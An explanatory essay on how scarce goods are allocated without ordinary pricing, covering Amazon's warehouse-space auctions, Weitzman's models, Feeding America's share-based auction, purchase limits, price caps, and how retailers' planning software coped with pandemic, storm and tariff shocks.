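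Amazon charges real fees to the independent sellers who keep goods in its warehouses. According to Amazon, any of them has been able to bid for extra space since March 2023. A seller states how much space it wants and the highest fee it would pay per cubic foot. Amazon accepts the highest bids first until the space runs out. Sellers then earn credits from sales of the additional stock. If the goods sell well, these credits can cancel the whole fee, but a seller who asked for too much space loses money. The fee works rather like a deposit on the seller's sales forecast. Amazon's *Holiday 2026* (2026) still lists these auctions for the 2026 Christmas season.

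Amazon allocates most of the space before the auctions, by giving each seller a monthly limit based on factors such as sales forecasts and how efficiently the seller has managed its stock. The auctions may also depend on more than the fee offered. In *How does Capacity Manager allocation work?*, a post on Amazon's forum, one seller reports bidding £3 per cubic foot and getting nothing in a round with a winning fee of £0.97. This is a single unconfirmed account, and the seller may have misunderstood the rules.

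Payment also affects who gets the resource. A seller with plenty of cash can risk a higher fee than a poorer one whose goods would sell just as well, whereas an optimiser compares only the weights in its objective. Some organisations avoid giving richer bidders this advantage by allotting all bidders equal budgets in an artificial currency.

Even when buyers have to pay the prices, a factory that buys a large share of the steel supply could understate its needs to push the price down. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, found that a mechanism generally needs larger messages when people act in their own interest than when they follow instructions. The market's advantage of needing only small messages therefore depends partly on the assumption that nobody behaves strategically.

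Ova (2026) argues in *Crisis without Collapse* that false information is a greater problem for planners than limited computing power. Ova claims that planners can't learn people's true preferences and costs unless those people face real budgets, because they can otherwise exaggerate without giving anything up. That claim is probably too strong, since a planner can sometimes check reports against other evidence.

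Vaccari shows how little evidence such a check might need. Suppose that sellers have goods of quality 0, 1 or 2 and buyers are of type 0 or 1. A registry that has everyone's true values adds them up, divides the total by 3 and announces only the remainder. If the total is 14, the remainder is 2. A seller who reports quality 2 instead of 0 raises the reported total to 16, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the mechanism cancels all trade. Any single lie changes the remainder, so nobody can gain by lying alone, but two people who lie together can escape detection.

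The registry must get its information from somewhere other than the reports. A retailer's warehouse records could provide data on stock and past sales. It is harder to think of a record that would show how much a factory would lose without steel it has always received.

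## Who gets a scarce good when it is not sold for money?

When there is no time to make more of a scarce good, the only decision left is who gets it. A market price gives it to the people who will pay the most. Governments, charities and shops also use equal rations, queues, lotteries, formulas based on need, and auctions with invented money. The best method depends largely on how much the organiser can find out about each person's needs.

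### Prices, lotteries and need

Suppose a relief agency has two heaters for four households, each of which wants one. On a common scale, their needs are 10, 8, 3 and 1, for a total of 22. If the households have equal incomes, the most each will pay is proportional to its need. At a price of 5, the households with needs of 10 and 8 buy the heaters, which meets 18 units of need. A lottery would give each household an even chance of getting a heater, so it would meet 11 units on average.

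Now suppose that the households with the smaller needs are richer, and that each will pay its need multiplied by an income factor.

| Need | Most it will pay if incomes are equal | Income factor | Most it will pay if incomes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

At a price of 11, the heaters go to the households with needs of 3 and 1. This meets a total need of only 4, far less than the lottery does.

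A planner who can measure need accurately meets needs totalling 18 in both cases, so the result depends on how accurate the measurement is. If the planner knows only that the household with a need of 1 already has a working heater, a lottery among the other three meets needs totalling 14 on average. If the planner asks households how great their need is, each has a reason to answer 10, and the planner has to draw lots again.

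The economist Martin Weitzman studied the general problem in 1977. Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compared a single market-clearing price with an equal ration for everyone. He had in mind goods that society wants to distribute by need, such as basic food and medical help, and he assumed that the government can't tell who needs more. In his model, a household facing a price *p* buys

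*A* − *B* × *λ* × *p* + *ε*.

Here *ε* is the household's need compared with the average, and *λ* is how much an extra dollar matters to it. *λ* averages 1 and is higher for poorer households. *A* and *B* are constants. In the ideal distribution, each household gets what it would buy if everyone had the same income.

An equal ration ignores differences in need, so it misses the ideal by *ε*. The market price takes account of need but also of income, so it misses by *Bp*(*λ* − 1). Weitzman squared these errors and averaged them over all households. If need and income are unrelated, the result is

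advantage of the price = variance of *ε* − *B*²*p*² × variance of *λ*.

Suppose that households' needs for sugar differ with a standard deviation of 3 kilos, and that differences in income change their purchases with a standard deviation of 2 kilos. The advantage of using a price over equal rations is the difference between the squares of these numbers, 9 − 4, or 5. If a bad harvest then doubles the price, the effect of income doubles to 4 kilos. The advantage becomes 9 − 16, or −7, so equal rations do better. A worse shortage therefore strengthens the case for rationing, as Weitzman notes in a footnote.

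The same number can be calculated from sales records, as twice the variance of purchases among households with the same income minus the variance among all households. In the sugar example before the bad harvest, that is 2 × 9 − 13, or 5 again. A planner could use this calculation to decide which goods to ration, but only if people have already been buying sugar at a price and somebody can match their purchases to their incomes.

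Weitzman's comparison assumes a fixed supply, so a higher price can't bring in more sugar. It also leaves out the money that buyers pay, which Weitzman warned might matter more than anything else. At a price of 11, the relief agency would take in 22, which it could give to the two cold households. Weitzman also considered letting people sell their ration coupons. Both buyer and seller gain, but the good may end up with people who need it less. If the household with a need of 10 won a heater, a richer household could offer 11 for it, and the winner would sell.

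Later work also finds that inequality can justify rationing. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution through markets*, find that if buyers' incomes differ greatly, the best policy may include a price cap that leaves some buyers without the good. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, study an official who knows a category each person belongs to, such as an age group, but not how much that person deserves help. In this model, allocating the good cheaply or for free reduces the total value people get from it but can make the outcome fairer.

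### Feeding America's queue

Feeding America, a US charity, has allocated donated food first by a formula based on need and then through a market of its own. The food goes to more than 200 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Much of it is surplus stock from companies, such as the 25,000 pounds of tinned fruit that a Walmart warehouse in Georgia might have and be unable to sell. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped to design the market, describes the earlier formula in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017).

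Until 2005, Feeding America ranked food banks in a queue by comparing the food each had already received with its "Goal Factor", which was roughly the number of poor people in its area relative to the national average. When a donor offered a truckload, Feeding America contacted the food bank at the head of the queue, which had four to six hours to accept and had to collect the food at its own expense. A food bank that refused lost its place just as if it had accepted. Feeding America could offer each load to only about ten food banks before it had to return the load to the donor.

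The formula was meant to offer the same weight of food for every client, and it did so almost exactly. A food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor received 1.01% more. But the formula counted a pound of potatoes as equal to a pound of cereal. Feeding America also supplied only about a quarter of the food that food banks handled and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

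Prendergast argues that Feeding America could have improved its formula somewhat, for instance by sending less but better food to the areas with the most poverty. But he thinks that without data on what food banks already had, no formula would have done nearly as well as the system that replaced Feeding America's.

### Bidding with shares

Since July 2005, food banks have bid for truckloads in an auction called the Choice System, using shares, an artificial currency that buys nothing else. Feeding America gave each food bank an opening balance in proportion to its Goal Factor, so budgets depend on local poverty rather than fundraising skill.

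The committee that designed the system included eight food bank directors, some of whom distrusted markets. One of them, John Arnold of Western Michigan, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Prendergast found that the directors mostly worried about details that might favour large food banks, and the committee wrote many of the rules to prevent such favouritism.

Feeding America holds two auctions each weekday and lists the food at least two hours before bidding closes. Bids are sealed, so a large food bank can't have an employee wait until the last second to outbid a small one. The highest bidder pays what it bid and collects the load. Small food banks that can't use a whole truckload may bid together and split it.

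Food banks can make negative bids, as low as −2,000 shares, and a food bank that wins with one receives shares for taking the load. Donors want their warehouses cleared, and under the old system Feeding America had to press food banks to accept things nobody wanted.

Food banks with a Goal Factor below the median can borrow shares without interest if a load costs more than they have saved. They repay the loan with at least half of the shares they receive each night.

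At midnight, Feeding America redistributes all the shares spent that day, again in proportion to Goal Factor. If food banks spent 10,000 shares, two food banks that each account for 2% of the total Goal Factor would receive 200 shares each. If one of them had spent 1,000 shares on cereal and the other had bought nothing, the first would end the day 800 shares down and the second 200 up.

When food donations grow, Feeding America also increases the number of shares by the same percentage. This keeps prices fairly steady, so past prices help food banks decide how much to bid.

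An artificial currency wouldn't help the relief agency allocate its two heaters. If each household received 100 coupons that were good for nothing else, all four would bid 100 and the agency would have to draw lots. Shares work because more food arrives every day, so a food bank that doesn't bid today can buy something it wants more later. Prendergast thinks the system succeeds mainly because of this steady flow and because food banks expect to keep taking part for many years.

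In the auctions from 2005 to 2011, a pound of cereal sold for as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks already had plenty of vegetables from local donors. Those with few donors tended to buy large amounts of cheap food, while better-supplied ones bought a little expensive food and left some shares unspent, which lowered prices for the rest. As a result, the poorly supplied food banks got 66% more cheap food and 10% more of the expensive kind than the old equal split would have given them. Arnold became one of the system's strongest supporters.

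The highest bid doesn't always come from the food bank with the greatest need. In November 2025, after a government shutdown disrupted programmes that supply baby formula, a Missouri food bank tried to buy a truckload. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* reports that the food bank won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost the formula to a New York food bank that bid 40,000, more than Missouri's entire balance. New York may have needed the formula more, or may simply have had more shares. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* reports that the Missouri food bank's daily income of shares is small. Spending its savings on formula would therefore have kept it from bidding on other food for some time.

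### How much of the gain came from bidding?

A later study, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022), estimates that the change of system made the food 21% more valuable, a gain of $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by choosing loads closer to home.

Altmann's *Choice by Design* investigates which features of the system produced the gain. The data covered 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017 but not food banks' stocks, which Altmann inferred from bids. For example, a food bank that had won a load was 35% less likely to bid for the same type of food over the following days, presumably because its shelves were full. Altmann used such patterns to estimate the changing needs of the 90 food banks that won at least 50 loads each, then simulated how the old queue would have served them.

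Altmann estimates that replacing the old queue with auctions raised welfare by the equivalent of 32.7% more food. Feeding America supplied an average of 320 tons a day, and the auctions could have done as much good with 215 tons as the queue would have done with all 320. On average, 87.9% of food banks were better off under the auctions. The food banks that lost tended to be those that had accepted almost anything others turned down.

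The queue did worse partly because food banks accepted food that other food banks could have used better. They didn't know when the next suitable offer would come, so they were about three times as willing to accept any given load.

Altmann also simulated two systems that lie between the queue and the auctions.

| System | Benefit, as tons of food a day | Added benefit | Share of the total gain |
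|---|---|---|---|
| Old queue, with about ten offers per load | 215 | – | – |
| Queue with offers to every food bank | 232 | 17 | 16% |
| Auctions held one load at a time | 270 | 38 | 36% |
| Auctions for many loads at once | 320 | 50 | 48% |

Auctioning loads one at a time lets food banks signal how strongly they want each one, which accounts for 36% of the gain. Another 48% comes from allocating in batches. A food bank that can see all of the day's loads can save its shelf space for the cereal it needs instead of filling it with pasta an hour earlier. The split is uncertain, because the added benefit could plausibly be from 4 to 66 tons for signalling and from 16 to 83 tons for batching.

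As a planner, Feeding America could also have collected a day's donations and assigned them as a batch without bidding, or found a faster way to offer each load to every food bank. So on the reading most favourable to planning, 64% of the gain didn't depend on bids.

That reading is probably too generous. Altmann measured the benefit of batching only in auctions, because simulating batches without bids was too difficult. So the 50 tons came from food banks that could compare about 30 loads a day and knew what was in their own warehouses. A planner comparing the same loads without knowing what the warehouses held might still have sent potatoes to Idaho.

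The planner could ask food banks to rank the day's loads, much as some cities ask parents to rank schools. This would prevent the worst mistakes. But a food bank that had run out of baby formula and one that merely wanted more could both rank it first, whereas their bids would differ.

Stock records would probably help more. Altmann attributes about 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bids to changes in what food banks had in stock. Alibaba's ordering software already has these records for the company's own warehouses, and it doesn't need their managers to bid. If every food bank shared its stock records, an optimiser could assign the loads and calculate shadow prices for cereal and potatoes. The optimiser would still have to predict irregular local donations, and the food banks are independent organisations that might not report everything. Feeding America could train software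 on its years of bids, but the bids would become outdated if it stopped the auctions.

Food banks would need to be able to refuse deliveries, whatever method a planner chose. When Altmann simulated random deliveries that food banks had to accept unless their stocks were already extremely high, the outcome was worse than if Feeding America had delivered nothing. Storing unwanted food takes space and volunteers' time. Offering each load only to the nearest food bank almost eliminated transport, but produced about 80% less benefit than the auctions.

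The Choice System shows that price signals don't require money or private owners, because Feeding America controls the currency and decides how much each food bank can spend. Food banks can see from prices in shares which foods are scarce, and they are rewarded for leaving a load to others. But shares do little to reward the companies that supply the food. Donations still rose by more than 100 million pounds after Feeding America adopted the system, according to Prendergast. Part of the increase came from food banks themselves, which offer each other about 12 million pounds of surplus food a year in exchange for shares.

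### Purchase limits

In a sudden shortage, shops seldom have time to design a currency, so they usually limit how much each customer can buy. The pandemic was a large test of how well this works. *Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) studied the purchases of 17,000 British households before the first lockdown in March 2020. Spending on staples such as rice and tinned food peaked at more than 80% above its level on the same day a year earlier.

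Most of the increase came from many more households than usual buying a little, though newspapers blamed a few greedy shoppers. Suppose 20 households in a street normally buy a packet of pasta each week, and one week 40 do. Demand doubles, but a limit of two packets per customer has no effect because each household buys only one. In the 30 product categories where demand rose most, purchases increased by 44% on average. O'Connell and colleagues calculate that a two-unit limit throughout the four weeks before lockdown would have reduced that increase only to 34%, even if nobody had made extra trips to get round it.

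A limit on each visit is also much weaker than the equal ration in Weitzman's model, because it doesn't reserve anything for people who come later. In Britain, households with the highest socioeconomic status increased their purchases in these categories by 54%, compared with 33% for those with the lowest. Some shops also set aside opening hours for elderly and vulnerable people, according to the Economics Observatory. These shops used age and health as a rough measure of need.

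Retailers often combine purchase limits with higher prices. In September 2026, Costco raised the price of its own brand of synthetic motor oil and limited purchases in the same week, according to Scripps News' *Retailers put new purchase limits on motor oil as supply crunch continues* (2026). A month earlier, Indian supermarkets and delivery apps limited customers to between one and five kilos of sugar, depending on the brand, according to the Telugu newspaper report *చక్కెర కొనుగోళ్లపై పరిమితులు* (Andhrajyothy, 2026). Sugar prices had already risen more than 40% in two months. These companies could have rationed by price alone but evidently chose not to, perhaps because they wanted to keep regular customers or stop people from buying to resell.

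### Price-gouging laws and price caps

Many American states ban steep price increases during emergencies. These price-gouging laws protect poorer buyers from being outbid, but they can leave shelves empty. Weber State University's *Price-Gouging Laws Created Shortages of Critical Goods During Early Pandemic* describes a study of online searches in 2020. People in states with such laws searched significantly more for places to buy hand sanitiser, with some evidence of the same pattern for toilet paper. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, published a summary of research linking the laws to more shop visits, and so to more contact between people during the pandemic.

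Both studies report associations. The researchers accounted for several differences between places, but states that had or activated these laws may also have differed in unmeasured ways. Online searches are also only an indirect sign of a shortage. Many shops kept their prices steady in 2020 to protect their reputations, so the laws may not have changed prices much.

A price cap can also send goods to the wrong places. *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026) examines the American petrol shortage of 1974, when federal controls kept the price down. The national shortage was about 9%. In Connecticut and Massachusetts, more than 90% of the filling stations surveyed had run out or were limiting sales, while stations in Idaho, Utah and three other states reported no problems.

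Suppose that ten towns would each buy 100 tankers of petrol at the capped price, but only 910 are available. Without a cap, the price would rise wherever petrol was scarcest, giving suppliers a reason to send it there. With a cap, suppliers get the same price everywhere, so they fill the nine towns that are cheapest to reach and send the last 10 tankers to the tenth, leaving it 90 short. If the first missing tanker in a town does 1 unit of harm, the second 2, and so on, this does 4,095 units of harm. The least harmful plan, leaving every town 9 short, does 450.

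Albrecht and colleagues estimate that sending petrol to the wrong places in 1974 did one to nine times as much harm as the overall shortage. They acknowledge that real markets are not quite as extreme as the example, because suppliers have contracts and stocks. Regulators' decisions and past consumption also affected where the petrol went. Their estimate values petrol by what drivers would pay for it, so it leaves out Weitzman's concern that some people can pay more only because they are richer.

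A planner who controlled all the tankers could send 91 to each town. A price cap on its own takes away suppliers' reason to send petrol where it is scarce, without making anyone responsible for sending it there.

Iran has combined a price with a ration. By August 2026, a US blockade and attacks on refineries had left it 15 million litres of petrol short each day, according to The Irish Times' *Long queues form at petrol stations in Iran* (2026). In September the government doubled the top-tier petrol price, which applies to heavy users, as Vujanovic (2026) reports in *Petrol prices to double under Iran's war economy*. Weitzman had pointed out that a well-chosen two-tier price can't do worse than a single price or an equal ration, though it is harder to run. A filling station can charge heavy users more only if it has a record of how much each driver has already bought, and that record can't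 show whether a heavy user is a taxi driver or someone with a large car.

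## How do automated planning systems cope with sudden shocks?

When a lockdown, a storm or a new tariff arrives, a planner has to ration existing goods and also notice the change, place different orders, move stock to where people now need it, and get somebody to produce more. Retailers have had plenty of practice at this since 2020, and their software seems to be best at moving stock and worst at recognising an event unlike any in its records.

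### Noticing that demand has changed

In SupplyChainBrain's *AI Allows Walmart to 'Even Anticipate' Changes in Supply Chain*, Indira Uppuluri, Walmart's head of supply chain technology, says that supply chains typically run on a 52-week forecast built from the previous year's purchases, and that the pandemic upended such plans overnight. Kaminski (2021), in *The Limits of Analytics During Black Swan Events*, studied a global manufacturer during the pandemic. In some cases demand shifted by over 60%, forecast errors rose by 500%, and the planning systems stopped working.

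Suppose a retailer sells about 100 kettles a week for 50 weeks, and then sales jump to 200. Two weeks later, the average over all 52 weeks is only 104. A planner who discarded everything before the jump would estimate 200, but from just two weeks of data. If weekly demand has a standard deviation of 30, that estimate could be wrong by 40 in either direction. The software therefore has to test whether the jump reflects a real change in demand before it discards the older data.

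*Learning When to Restart* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that compares the distribution of recent demand with that of earlier periods. If the two differ by more than chance is likely to explain, the program restarts and calculates orders only from data since the change. It doesn't need advance information about how often or how sharply demand will change.

They also proved that, over *T* weeks with *S* sudden changes, the program's total extra cost compared with a buyer who always knows the current distribution of demand grows roughly with √(*S* × *T*) in the worst case, and that no other method can do much better. Four times as many shocks over the same period would therefore about double the extra cost.

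A person can sometimes react before any new sales data arrive. John Aloysius, a supply chain professor quoted by Supply Chain Dive in 2020, pointed out that anyone reading the news could guess that people would buy more cleaning products and fewer clothes, while the forecasting models of the time could not. Analysts could add a variable marking the start of the pandemic, but the model would still need enough later data to estimate its effect. Software can now read the news too, and Walmart's supply chain teams have large language models alongside their forecasts, according to CIO Dive (2026). Even with news of a lockdown, planners still have to estimate how much more pasta people will buy.

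### Demand hidden by empty shelves

Sales data understate demand when goods run out, which is when a planner most needs reliable data. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries at 11 a.m. and records 100 sales, though customers wanted 200. A forecast based on that record will be too low, so the shop orders too little and runs out again. Even if the shop always ordered 10% more than it had last sold, it would need eight orders to catch up with demand.

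The researchers, most of whom work for the Chinese online grocer Dingdong, collected hourly records for 863 fresh products at 898 local stores. Staff restock at 6 a.m., when fewer than 2% of products are usually out of stock. By 8 p.m. the share has reached 26%, so evening sales understate demand the most.

Software can fill some of the gaps by estimating demand for the hours when a product was out of stock, based on the usual daily pattern, discounts, the weather and holidays. It keeps the recorded sales for all other hours. Forecasts based on the raw records underestimated demand by 7.37%. Filling in the missing hours first removed almost all of this bias, but improved overall accuracy by only 2.73%.

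Nobody can directly check estimates of the sales lost when goods are out of stock, because missed customers leave no record. The researchers therefore hid the sales for some hours when goods had been in stock, then tested how well the software could restore them. This is a fair test for ordinary conditions, but in a panic the missing demand may be unlike anything in the data. Customers who can't find rice may buy pasta instead, which makes demand for pasta look higher than it is.

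If a shop raised the price of strawberries until they lasted all day, its sales throughout the day would show demand at the new price. The shop would learn that strawberries were scarce, but it would have to estimate how many people had wanted them at the old price.

### Amazon in March 2020

In March 2020, Amazon ran short of bottled water and toilet paper, which had never been out of stock before, and its one- and two-day deliveries slipped by several days. Gizmodo blamed forecasts that relied on patterns in past behaviour. David Cox of IBM gave the example of a model that uses how often people eat out to predict where they buy groceries, and so stops working when they stop eating out.

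Amazon responded with a rule that gave priority to "household staples, medical supplies and other high-demand products" from 17 March to 5 April, according to Fox Business' *Coronavirus pushes Amazon to prioritize essential household, medical supplies*. Independent sellers could not create new shipments of anything else to Amazon's warehouses, and Amazon treated its wholesale suppliers similarly, according to the memo published in BGR's *Amazon Suspends Non-Essential Shipments Amid COVID-19 Crisis* (2020). Chain Drug Review lists six priority categories, including groceries, baby products, pet supplies, and beauty and personal care. Customers could still order other goods already in stock.

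The scarce resource was Amazon's capacity to receive goods. Its researchers later developed software that sets a shadow price for that capacity, but the price depends on profit. Suppose toilet paper earns a profit of 1 per unit of capacity and headphones earn 5. The software would admit the headphones first. People's greater need for toilet paper would change this only if it also raised the profit on toilet paper, and price-gouging laws and concern for reputation discourage steep price increases in an emergency. To put toilet paper first, Amazon would have had to give it a higher weight by hand, which is roughly what its rule did. The rule was blunt, however, and judging by the six categories, it admitted lipstick but not webcams for people working at home.

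Amazon also needed more workers, and it did use a price to attract them. It announced 100,000 new jobs and raised pay by $2 an hour.

### Inflated orders

Shortages distort the orders companies send each other as well as the sales they record. According to *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that shop sales of Pampers nappies varied only moderately while distributors' orders varied a great deal. This increase in variation from shops back to manufacturers is called the bullwhip effect. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), analyses four causes: forecast updates, large batch orders, price changes, and a "rationing game" among buyers.

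In the rationing game, a manufacturer has 120 kettles and two shops each want 100. The manufacturer divides the kettles in proportion to the orders, so if both shops order what they want, each gets 60. If the first shop orders 200 instead, it gets 80 and the second gets 40. The second shop then orders 200 as well, and each gets 60 again, but the manufacturer now has orders for 400 kettles when real demand is 200. If it expands production to match the orders, each shop will receive twice as many kettles as it wants.

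The manufacturer can remove the reason to exaggerate by instead offering each shop an equal share and passing on whatever a shop doesn't want to the others. Each shop then gets 60 whether it orders 100 or 1,000. In laboratory experiments in Amsterdam and Tilburg, described by the logistics research centre ZLC, participants ordered what they needed 45% of the time under this rule, and less than 10% of the time under the proportional one. They still misstated their needs more than half the time, even though they had nothing to gain from it. Equal shares also ignore differences in need.

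Charging more would also discourage inflated orders, but only if shops had to pay for everything they ordered, because a shop that can cancel without a penalty risks nothing by asking for 200.

### Human buyers and algorithms at Alibaba

From August 2020 to November 2021, Alibaba ran a contest on its Tmall marketplace between human buyers and ordering algorithms. Staff could previously ignore the software's advice, but in the contest its orders were final. China was locking down one city after another during this period. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AI vs. Human Buyers*, found that the human buyers panicked during lockdowns and ordered too much, while the algorithms kept both stockouts and stock levels lower.

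The products that people managed ran out more often despite larger orders. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* attributes this to suppliers taking longer to deliver large orders when every retailer wanted more. In an illustration by Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, doubling an order lengthens the lead time by 30% and reduces the fill rate by 20%.

Suppose a warehouse has 100 kettles and sells 10 a day. A normal order of 100 arrives in full after 10 days, just as the old stock runs out. With Xin's figures, an order of 200 would bring 160 kettles after 13 days. The warehouse would be empty for three days, losing 30 sales, and would then hold 60 more kettles than after a normal order.

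The first algorithm Alibaba tried used data such as page views and social media trends. The second also included a model of the supplier. Its training followed fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each side repeatedly chooses its best response to how the other has behaved so far. When the ordering program tries an order of 200, the supplier model delivers a smaller share of it and takes longer. The program earns less as a result, so it learns to keep its orders closer to normal.

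For goods with sales of $10 million a day, the researchers estimated that the first algorithm would add $19 million a year to profit, or about 0.5% of sales, and the second $31 million, or about 0.8%. By this estimate, more than a third of the larger gain comes from modelling the supplier.

Modelling suppliers would not prevent inflated orders in every case. Alibaba's software limited its orders because large ones arrived late, but in the two-shop example, ordering 200 kettles brings 80 instead of 60 without any delay. An algorithm could learn to exaggerate for the same reason a human buyer would, and if both shops used it, their orders might reach 200 each sooner than they would with human buyers.

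The algorithms were best at managing slow-moving products, such as Xin's example of the toilet brush, rather than toilet paper, which sells every day. If the human buyers managed more of the goods that everyone wants in a lockdown, some of their extra stockouts would have happened under either system. Products with frequent promotions and price changes also needed people, because someone had to coordinate orders with the marketing department. Suppliers sometimes gave human buyers inside information that no model had, and might have found it "weird" to have no person to deal with.

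By the end of the contest, algorithms ordered more than half of Tmall's products, including all the slow-moving ones. Alibaba's newer software, DeepStock, orders the bestsellers too.

### When staff override the software

A second comparison comes from a European online grocer in 2020. Its software added extra stock (safety stock) to the demand forecast to cover forecasting errors, and purchasing managers could change the amount. Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues found in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions* that managers departed further from the software's advice once the pandemic began. When the researchers simulated following that advice, the software did significantly better than the managers.

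The software itself was slow to raise the safety stock after a shock, because it calculated the stock from the whole record of past errors. Suppose forecasts are typically wrong by 30 kettles a week and the safety stock is 1.5 times the typical error, or 45. Then errors jump to 90 for two weeks. Averaged with 50 ordinary weeks (using squared errors, as in a standard deviation), the typical error rises only to 34, and the safety stock to 51. If the recent errors count for half of the average, the safety stock rises to about 101. The researchers tested methods that let the estimated uncertainty change over time in this way, and they did better than the existing software.

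This result concerns only how much extra stock to hold. The grocer's managers found the demand forecasts hard to change, so the study does not show whether people would have predicted demand better. Someone who knows from the news that a lockdown is coming may still misjudge how many tins to stock.

### Rerouting stock

A winter storm is an easier shock to plan for, because meteorologists forecast it days in advance and retailers have records of many earlier ones. Before the storm of January 2026, Walmart's software used past weather and sales to place water and ice melt near the affected areas several days earlier than was possible without AI, according to Fortune (2026). Sales of such products can rise by 50% to 500% as people prepare. Walmart also sent hundreds of thousands of other goods to secondary distribution centres in case their original destinations had to close.

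The company tests such changes on a digital twin, a simulated copy of its logistics network. Planners can close a warehouse in the simulation, see which shops would run short, and assign those shops to another warehouse before the snow falls. For online orders, the software recalculates the best warehouse and route automatically. Walmart's *Moving Before the Storm* (2026) states that the technology does not replace planners' judgment. Uppuluri told CIO Dive that in sudden events such as a fire, the systems also recommend actions and staff carry them out.

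In Mexico City, Walmart's "Self-Healing Inventory" system redirects goods without needing approval when too many pile up in one place. PYMNTS's *Walmart Extends US Supply Chain Changes to Global Operations* reports Walmart's claim that the system has saved more than $55 million, but the saving depends on what staff would otherwise have done with the surplus.

Walmart owns the stock, so it needs no internal prices to redistribute it. But the software can only move goods the company already has or has ordered.

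### Getting more produced

A planner who needs more masks or ball bearings can order factories to make a certain number. Alternatively, the planner can offer a price and let each factory decide how many to make. If the planner knew the factories' costs exactly, either method could produce the same result. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which is better when the planner has to choose before the costs are known. The answer is approximately

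*Δ* = *σ*² × (*B″* + *C″*) / (2 × *C″*²).

*Δ* is the expected advantage, in money, of setting a price instead of a quantity. *σ*² is the variance of the planner's error in estimating marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. *C″* is how much marginal cost rises with each further unit. *B″* is the corresponding change in the benefit of one more unit, which is negative because the first masks do more good than later ones.

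Suppose a planner expects the best output to be 20 units, where one more unit would cost 10 and bring a benefit of 10. The marginal cost is equally likely to turn out 2 higher or 2 lower than expected, so its variance, *σ*², is 4. It also rises by 2 with each extra unit, so *C″* is 2. If the cost turns out 2 higher and the planner has offered a price of 10, the factory cuts its output to 19, where one more unit again costs 10. If the planner has instead ordered 20 units, the factory makes 20 whatever the cost.

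| If costs turn out 2 higher | Benefit falls slowly (*B″* = −1) | Benefit falls steeply (*B″* = −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Best output | 19.33 | 19.67 |
| Loss with a price of 10 (output 19) | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| Loss with an order for 20 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Advantage of the price | 0.5 | −1 |

The losses are the same if costs turn out 2 lower, so the last row also gives *Δ*. With a price, the factory responds to its own costs but not to how badly people need the goods. The more a few extra or missing units matter, the more harm this does.

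Weitzman's example of the second case is a specialised ball bearing. If a planned economy makes too few, machines and materials stand idle all along the production line, while a surplus only sits in storage. A rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights is similar, because offering airlines a price might bring too few planes. Ordering the right number is safer, even though some of the airlines that have to fly will have higher costs than others. Weitzman thought the argument for quantity orders was much weaker for food crops, which go almost directly to consumers.

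Emergencies often raise costs and needs together, which strengthens the case for quantity orders. Suppose that in the first column of the table, each mask becomes worth 2 more when it costs 2 more to make, and 2 less when it costs 2 less. The best output is still 20, but a factory facing a fixed price of 10 would cut production during the emergency, and the advantage of the price would fall from 0.5 to −1.5.

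Having many suppliers favours prices. If four factories with unrelated but otherwise comparable costs share the output in the second column, the advantage of a price rises from −1 to 0.5, because their errors partly cancel out and the factories with lower costs produce more.

In this model, a planner announces a price and then leaves it alone, so the formula doesn't compare planning with a market. A market price could rise during the emergency and increase the supply of masks, though it would respond to what buyers could pay. Weitzman also pointed out that the choice would stop mattering if planners could adjust their instructions continually and producers responded at once. Software that revises its orders every day comes closer to meeting the first condition, but it helps less with the second, since a factory may need weeks to install a machine.

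### The tariffs of 2025

A tariff reaches a retailer as a higher cost. Value the Markets' *Walmart says it will raise prices due to tariff costs* reports that Amazon and many of its independent sellers imported goods early, before the American tariffs of 2025 took effect. Companies could use AI to simulate how a tariff or a change of supplier would affect their costs, according to Fortune (2025). Walmart said in May that it would adjust its forecasts and agree new quantities with suppliers over time, HomePage News reported. Some suppliers replaced aluminium, which had a tariff, with fibreglass, which did not, according to Channels TV (2025). These suppliers responded to a higher price much as Hayek's tin users did, except that a government had caused the increase.

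Managers had to decide how much of the cost of the tariffs to pass on to customers. In May, Walmart's chief executive warned that the company could not absorb all of it, according to Grocery Dive, and its finance chief said there was a limit to what any retailer could bear. Two days later, President Trump told Walmart to "eat the tariffs" (Fortune, 2025). Fortune reported that by August the company had accepted lower profits on some items and its prices had risen by 1%, and that more of the cost was still to come as it replaced older stock.

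*Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs* (Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez, 2025) uses daily prices from major American retailers to measure the effect of the tariffs on shoppers. It estimates that 20% of the tariffs had passed through to retail prices, so a 10% tariff raised the price of an affected product by about 2%. Prices of imported goods rose about twice as much as those of domestic ones. By September 2025 the tariffs had added about 0.7 percentage points to the consumer price index.

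The 20% figure does not mean companies absorbed four-fifths of the cost. Suppose a retailer imports a kettle for 6 and sells it for 10. A 10% tariff adds 0.60 to its cost. If the shelf price rises by 2%, or 0.20, the shopper pays a third of the tariff.

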